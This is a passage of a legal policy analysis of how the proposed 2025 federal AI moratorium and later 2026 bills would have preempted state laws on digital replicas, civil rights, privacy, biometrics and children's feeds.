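Congress may still limit state laws of this kind. The NO FAKES Act, a bill from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons, would create federal rules on digital replicas. It would also preempt future state laws on the subject, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes*, from Blackburn's office. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would put a federal right in their place.

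### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Blackburn feared that the moratorium would displace the ELVIS Act. Cruz told Privacy Daily that the Senate text did not affect the act "in any way" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Three days later, the two senators nevertheless agreed on new wording.

The Blackburn-Cruz compromise cut the pause to five years and named several kinds of law as examples of generally applicable laws. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* quotes the list as including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity. PYMNTS adds laws that protect a person's name, image, voice and likeness. The compromise did not name election advertising, although a candidate depicted in a deepfake might have relied on the protection for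 likenesses.

The exemption came with the condition that a law not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes. The dispute was over which laws had to meet this condition.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that every type of law on the list of exemptions had to meet the condition of not burdening AI disproportionately. The list ended with common law, the body of rules that judges develop through their decisions. If the condition applied only to common law, the ELVIS Act would have been exempt simply because it is a right-of-publicity law. But a comma separated the condition from the list, which Arnold and Bullock take as a strong sign that it applied to every item. They also reason that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately,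 whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act easily could.

On their reading, the ELVIS Act would probably have failed the condition because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. EPIC (2025) agreed, arguing that laws against AI-driven harms burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". Songwriters of North America, which represents some of the people the compromise was supposed to protect, also opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

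R Street, which supported the moratorium, rejected this interpretation. In its view, generally applicable laws had been exempt all along, and the compromise only confirmed this by naming some of them. It thought the greater danger was that states would stretch the exemption to pass AI regulation under another name.

Arnold and Bullock's grammatical argument is stronger. R Street explains what the list was for, but not what effect the burden condition would have if every named law was exempt anyway. Its strongest point, which it only implies, is that courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that defeats its evident purpose. Senators who specifically named rights of publicity presumably did not mean to deny the exemption to Tennessee's law, the best-known new one on the subject. Tennessee could also have argued that a burden is not "undue" if people's voices cannot be protected without it.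 But the condition covered undue *or* disproportionate burdens, so Tennessee would have had to show that the burden on AI was not disproportionate either.

The ELVIS Act may have been safer under the House text than under the compromise meant to protect it. The House test depended on how a law treats AI compared with other systems, and the ELVIS Act uses the same words for both. The compromise focused on the burden a law places on AI, where the act is most vulnerable. The House text would also have let Tennessee prosecute violations.

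Arnold and Bullock think any company facing enforcement could have sued Tennessee to stop it, even if the moratorium were read in the state's favor. A coalition of more than 130 organizations similarly warned the Senate that the vague standard would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law.

Blackburn supported the compromise for about a day. On June 29 the senator was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", Gross (2025) reported in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’*. Late on June 30 Blackburn called the language "unacceptable", citing child safety rather than the ELVIS Act. Blackburn said the compromise did less to let states protect children from AI than the Kids Online Safety Act, which the senator had recently reintroduced.

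## Would general consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws have been caught?

Most lawyers who analyzed the moratorium expected general laws, such as bans on discrimination and deceptive trade practices, to remain enforceable against companies that use AI. The text supported that view less clearly than they suggested, and one critic concluded that the moratorium would have blocked almost any state civil case involving a computer. The moratorium would have been more likely to displace privacy laws, because many include rules on automated decisions.

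### The literal reading

David Brody, a civil-rights and technology lawyer, gives the broadest interpretation in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (Brody, 2025). He analyzes the House text phrase by phrase, and much of his argument depends on the word "regulating". All laws regulate something, so in Brody's view a general law regulates an AI system as soon as a state applies it to one, and it can fall under the ban without mentioning AI.

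Brody then argues that "automated decision system" means any meaningful use of a computer. On this reading, nearly everything a computer does with data is data analytics. Almost any output is a "simplified output" because it is simpler than machine code, and scores, classifications and recommendations are only examples. An output "materially" influences a decision if it contributes to the decision at all.

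Brody's reading of "regulating" fits the text better. The text does not require a law to single out AI, and the drafters would hardly have needed an exception for generally applicable laws if the ban had never reached them. The Supreme Court has also let an older ban on state regulation displace general laws, holding in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the Airline Deregulation Act stopped states from using their deceptive-practices laws against airlines' fare advertising. But that act covers laws "relating to" rates, routes and services, which is a broader phrase than "regulating".

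The argument about automated decision systems goes too far. "Simplified" would mean nothing if it described every output, and the definition's three examples all condense an analysis into a short result, which an email or a video call does not do. This weakens some of Brody's more surprising predictions, such as the claim that the moratorium could have blocked school rules against smartphones in classrooms. The objection doesn't affect lawsuits over credit scores or algorithms that deny insurance claims, since both easily fit the definition.

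### "And" or "or"?

The exception for civil laws had three conditions: that a law mainly help AI deployment, that its requirements on AI come from federal law or pass the comparable-functions test, and that any fee or bond be reasonable and equal. Brody concludes that a law had to meet all three because they were joined by "and". An ordinary consumer-protection statute would fail the first, because it was not written mainly to help AI deployment.

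Brody also argues, incorrectly, that the first two conditions were practically impossible to meet together because one rewards special treatment for AI and the other requires equal treatment. A statute that only waived a permit for AI companies would meet all three conditions, since it would help them and impose no requirement or fee.

A better objection to reading "and" literally is that the second condition's express mention of generally applicable laws would then have almost no effect. Hardly any such law has the primary purpose of helping AI, so hardly any could meet every condition. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

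Brody points out that replacing "and" with "or" does not solve the problem. Any law without a fee or bond would then have been exempt under the third condition, however heavily it regulated AI. Even the Colorado AI Act's duty of care would have survived. Frazier and Thierer list the conditions as separate exceptions without addressing this problem. Zweifel-Keegan does the same in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis of the committee text for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

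The most sensible interpretation exempts a law if it mainly helped AI deployment or if it met both equal-treatment conditions. This gives every clause some effect and fits what supporters said the moratorium was for. But a court would have had to regroup the conditions to adopt this interpretation, and a company with money at stake would have urged the court to follow the text as written. Brody predicted at least five to ten years of litigation even if courts eventually narrowed the moratorium.

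### The narrow reading

Frazier and Thierer describe the moratorium as aimed only at laws that single out AI. They argue that general laws would survive because courts might hold that such laws do not "regulate" AI at all, and because a law that did regulate AI would qualify for the exception if it treated AI like comparable technology.

In a law-firm commentary, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025) similarly wrote that the provision did not appear intended to affect neutral laws such as deceptive-practices statutes or general privacy laws. Zweifel-Keegan also thought the exceptions were meant to spare laws that treat a harmful outcome the same whether or not AI was involved.

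For doubtful cases, Frazier and Thierer cite the presumption against preemption, a rule that federal law does not displace the states' historic powers unless Congress clearly intended it to. States have long used those powers in consumer protection and civil rights. But states could not have counted on the presumption because, as Frazier and Thierer acknowledge, lawyers debate whether it applies to express preemption. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause and looked to the statute's plain wording instead.

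The argument from the exception is sounder, but Frazier and Thierer misapply it when they advise states on how to write new laws. Instead of a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending, they suggest strengthening anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". The moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems and did not count them among the non-AI systems used for comparison. A law written this way would regulate only a covered technology, so it would probably fail the comparable-functions test. A state would have done better to prohibit discrimination in lending without mentioning automation.

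### A lending case under both readings

Suppose a state attorney general sues a lender whose scoring software gives worse results to a protected group. The state relies on an ordinary civil-rights statute that doesn't mention software.

| Question | Brody's reading | Frazier and Thierer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute regulate AI? | Yes, once the state applies it to the software | Probably not, because it does not single out AI |
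| Must its main purpose be to help AI? | Yes, so it does not qualify for the exception | No |
| Does it pass the comparable-functions test? | Possibly, but this cannot save it | Yes, because the same ban applies without AI |
| Can the state sue? | No | Yes |

If a court did not require the statute to help AI, the case would depend on the comparable-functions test. The lender could argue that there is nothing to compare its software with, because another company's scoring formula is also an automated decision system, and a loan officer is a person, not one of the "models and systems" in the text. The state could point to a written underwriting manual that sets fixed limits on income and debt, which is arguably a system and does a comparable job. The same ban on discrimination applies to a lender that uses such a manual.

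The state's argument is better, and Brody accepts a similar one that a law against refusing customers because of their race might pass the test if it applied equally to physical and online stores. The test would be harder to pass where the online practice has no older equivalent. Brody mentions a District of Columbia lawsuit that accuses Meta of steering ads for higher education by race on Facebook and Instagram. Newspapers also carry ads, but they don't select different ones for each reader.

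The state could also argue that its ban falls under the exception for requirements imposed under federal law, because federal law bans discrimination in lending too. That argument would help only where the state and federal bans match. Brody notes that state civil-rights laws are on average more protective than federal ones, particularly on sexual orientation and gender identity.

The remedy would also matter. An order to stop discriminating or to pay damages would apply equally to a lender that used a paper manual. But an order to test the software for bias every year would look more like a performance requirement for AI, and the lender could have challenged it even after losing the main argument.

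### Privacy laws

Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee published its text, by Zweifel-Keegan's count. These laws typically let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them. Cantwell lists 17 states that also let people opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of their personal data for significant decisions. The same 17 require companies to assess the risks of certain data processing, including profiling.

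The opt-outs would probably have become unenforceable. They restrict systems that evaluate people to make decisions about them, which is close to the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system. They would also fail the comparable-functions test, because consumers have no matching right to refuse evaluation under a paper manual. An opt-out may treat a neural network and a simple statistical formula alike, but the moratorium covered both, so neither could serve as the non-AI counterpart.

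State Representative Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP that the moratorium would probably preempt the law's profiling provisions even though they never mention artificial intelligence. He also thought no judge or jury could find the boundary between AI and older statistical methods. Under the House text, they would rarely have needed to find it, because statistical modeling was enough to make something an automated decision system.

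Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who worked on privacy law, disagreed. He told the IAPP that preempting so many states' laws would cause a major legal fight, and that companies already able to comply had no reason to resist. He was predicting how companies would act rather than interpreting the moratorium's text. A company willing to offer opt-outs could still have used the moratorium as a defense once a state sued it.

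The risk assessments would have been partly enforceable. Under Cantwell's interpretation, a state could no longer have required a company to assess its AI systems, but could have required assessments of other risky uses of personal data. Frazier and Thierer also accept that states could lose rules for AI within a privacy law, such as an amendment that requires impact assessments only from companies using AI models. They contrast such rules with ones that also apply to "other data analytics tools", but many of those tools would have been automated decision systems.

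Most analysts expected the rest of these laws to stand because the other rights do not depend on how a company makes decisions. A person can ask a company to delete an address from a mailing list whether or not the company uses AI. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the remaining provisions must be severable, meaning that they can operate without the blocked ones, as a right to delete data clearly can. A company might have argued that the moratorium blocked enforcement of any "law or regulation", not just the offending provision, but courts normally leave the valid parts of a statute in force if they work independently and the legislature would have wanted to keep them.

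Haykel rates preemption of the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act "possible". The act lets people opt out of "solely automated" profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Haykel thinks a court might apply the moratorium only to laws whose title or main focus is AI, but that this would conflict with the moratorium's plain meaning. The rating covers the whole act, although the reason for it concerns only the opt-out. Separate ratings would be more accurate, with "likely" for the opt-out and "unlikely" for the rights to access, correct and delete data.

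California was drafting separate rules on automated decision-making under its privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the draft covered systems that "replace human decision making", while the moratorium also covered those that only "materially influence" it. The moratorium would have reached every system in that part of California's definition and many others. Because the rules were regulations, a court could have blocked them without affecting the consumer rights in the statute. California finalized the rules in September 2025, after the Senate had removed the moratorium.

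### Biometric data and children's feeds

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Brody lists it among the laws the moratorium would eliminate. Zweifel-Keegan leaves the question open, suggesting that the answer might depend on whether the act covers any technology outside the federal definition of AI.

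The act had a reasonable chance of surviving. The duty to get consent begins when a company collects the data, regardless of how it later uses them, and applies whether a device only stores fingerprints or also uses AI to match them. The argument would be weaker for face recognition, because nearly all current products use AI. Haykel raises the same problem with Maine's law on facial surveillance, but acknowledges that a court might treat that law as a general one on the technology.

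People usually enforce the Illinois act through private lawsuits, so whether the moratorium would have displaced the act also depends on whether it covered those suits. Brody argues that it did, because a state court enforces state law even when both parties are private. Brody cites *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional free-speech limits to a private defamation suit. That case supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because the Court was interpreting the Constitution, not the word "enforce" in a statute.

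State limits on children's social-media feeds were at risk mainly because feeds are made up of recommendations. Haykel rates it "possible" that laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah would have been displaced, though none appears to have been an intended target. New York's law directly regulates a recommendation system by restricting algorithmic feeds for minors and requiring parental consent. Utah's also bans autoplay and infinite scroll for minors, but those bans were safer because a page can scroll endlessly without AI. The Blackburn-Cruz compromise later included child online safety among the kinds of law it would spare, subject to its condition on burdening AI.

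### The attorneys general's objection

Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium in a letter to Congress in May 2025. They called it "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms associated with AI", as Gorecki and colleagues reported. They warned that it put hundreds of existing and pending laws at risk, including profiling opt-outs and risk assessments. Their position on privacy was closer to Cantwell's than to Brody's, because they expected to lose parts of privacy laws, not all civil enforcement involving computers.

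They did not object to every federal rule on AI. An earlier bipartisan letter had recommended a federal framework that focused on high-risk systems and transparency and let states help enforce it. The moratorium included no such framework. Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, told the IAPP that the moratorium would reduce rights people already had and leave them with "nothing to fall back on".

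Frazier and Thierer reply that the moratorium would not have left a regulatory vacuum, because states could still have enforced their consumer-protection, data-breach and data-security laws. They address the fear of losing all protection but not Kemp's complaint, because a ban on deception does not give anyone the right to refuse profiling. Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law that would give people that right.

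### Where later federal bills drew the line

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, according to Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the idea. A coalition of 36 attorneys general objected again (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

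In March 2026, Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a draft that set different limits on state law. It would restrict state regulation of AI development but preserve some state consumer-protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. House Democrats introduced an opposing bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, on the same day.

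The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also centers on the distinction between developing AI and using it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would preempt for three years state laws on developing AI models, but spare general laws and laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that even this narrower preemption had brought Trahan significant criticism.

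Under the June draft, the state in the lending example could sue without having to find a non-AI system that does the same job. The profiling opt-outs would also be much safer from preemption, because they restrict how a company uses a system rather than how a developer builds it. California's AB 2013 would be a clear candidate for preemption, since it requires developers to describe their training data. Some laws would be hard to classify. If a state required every lender to use a model that its developer had tested for bias, the rule would formally apply to use but also affect development.

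On July 23, the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That description suggests the bill threatens frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not civil-rights or privacy statutes. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with similar duties for developers, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

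In the Senate, Cruz negotiated a separate bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so its effect on general laws was unknown. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

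Democrats won both chambers in that election. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
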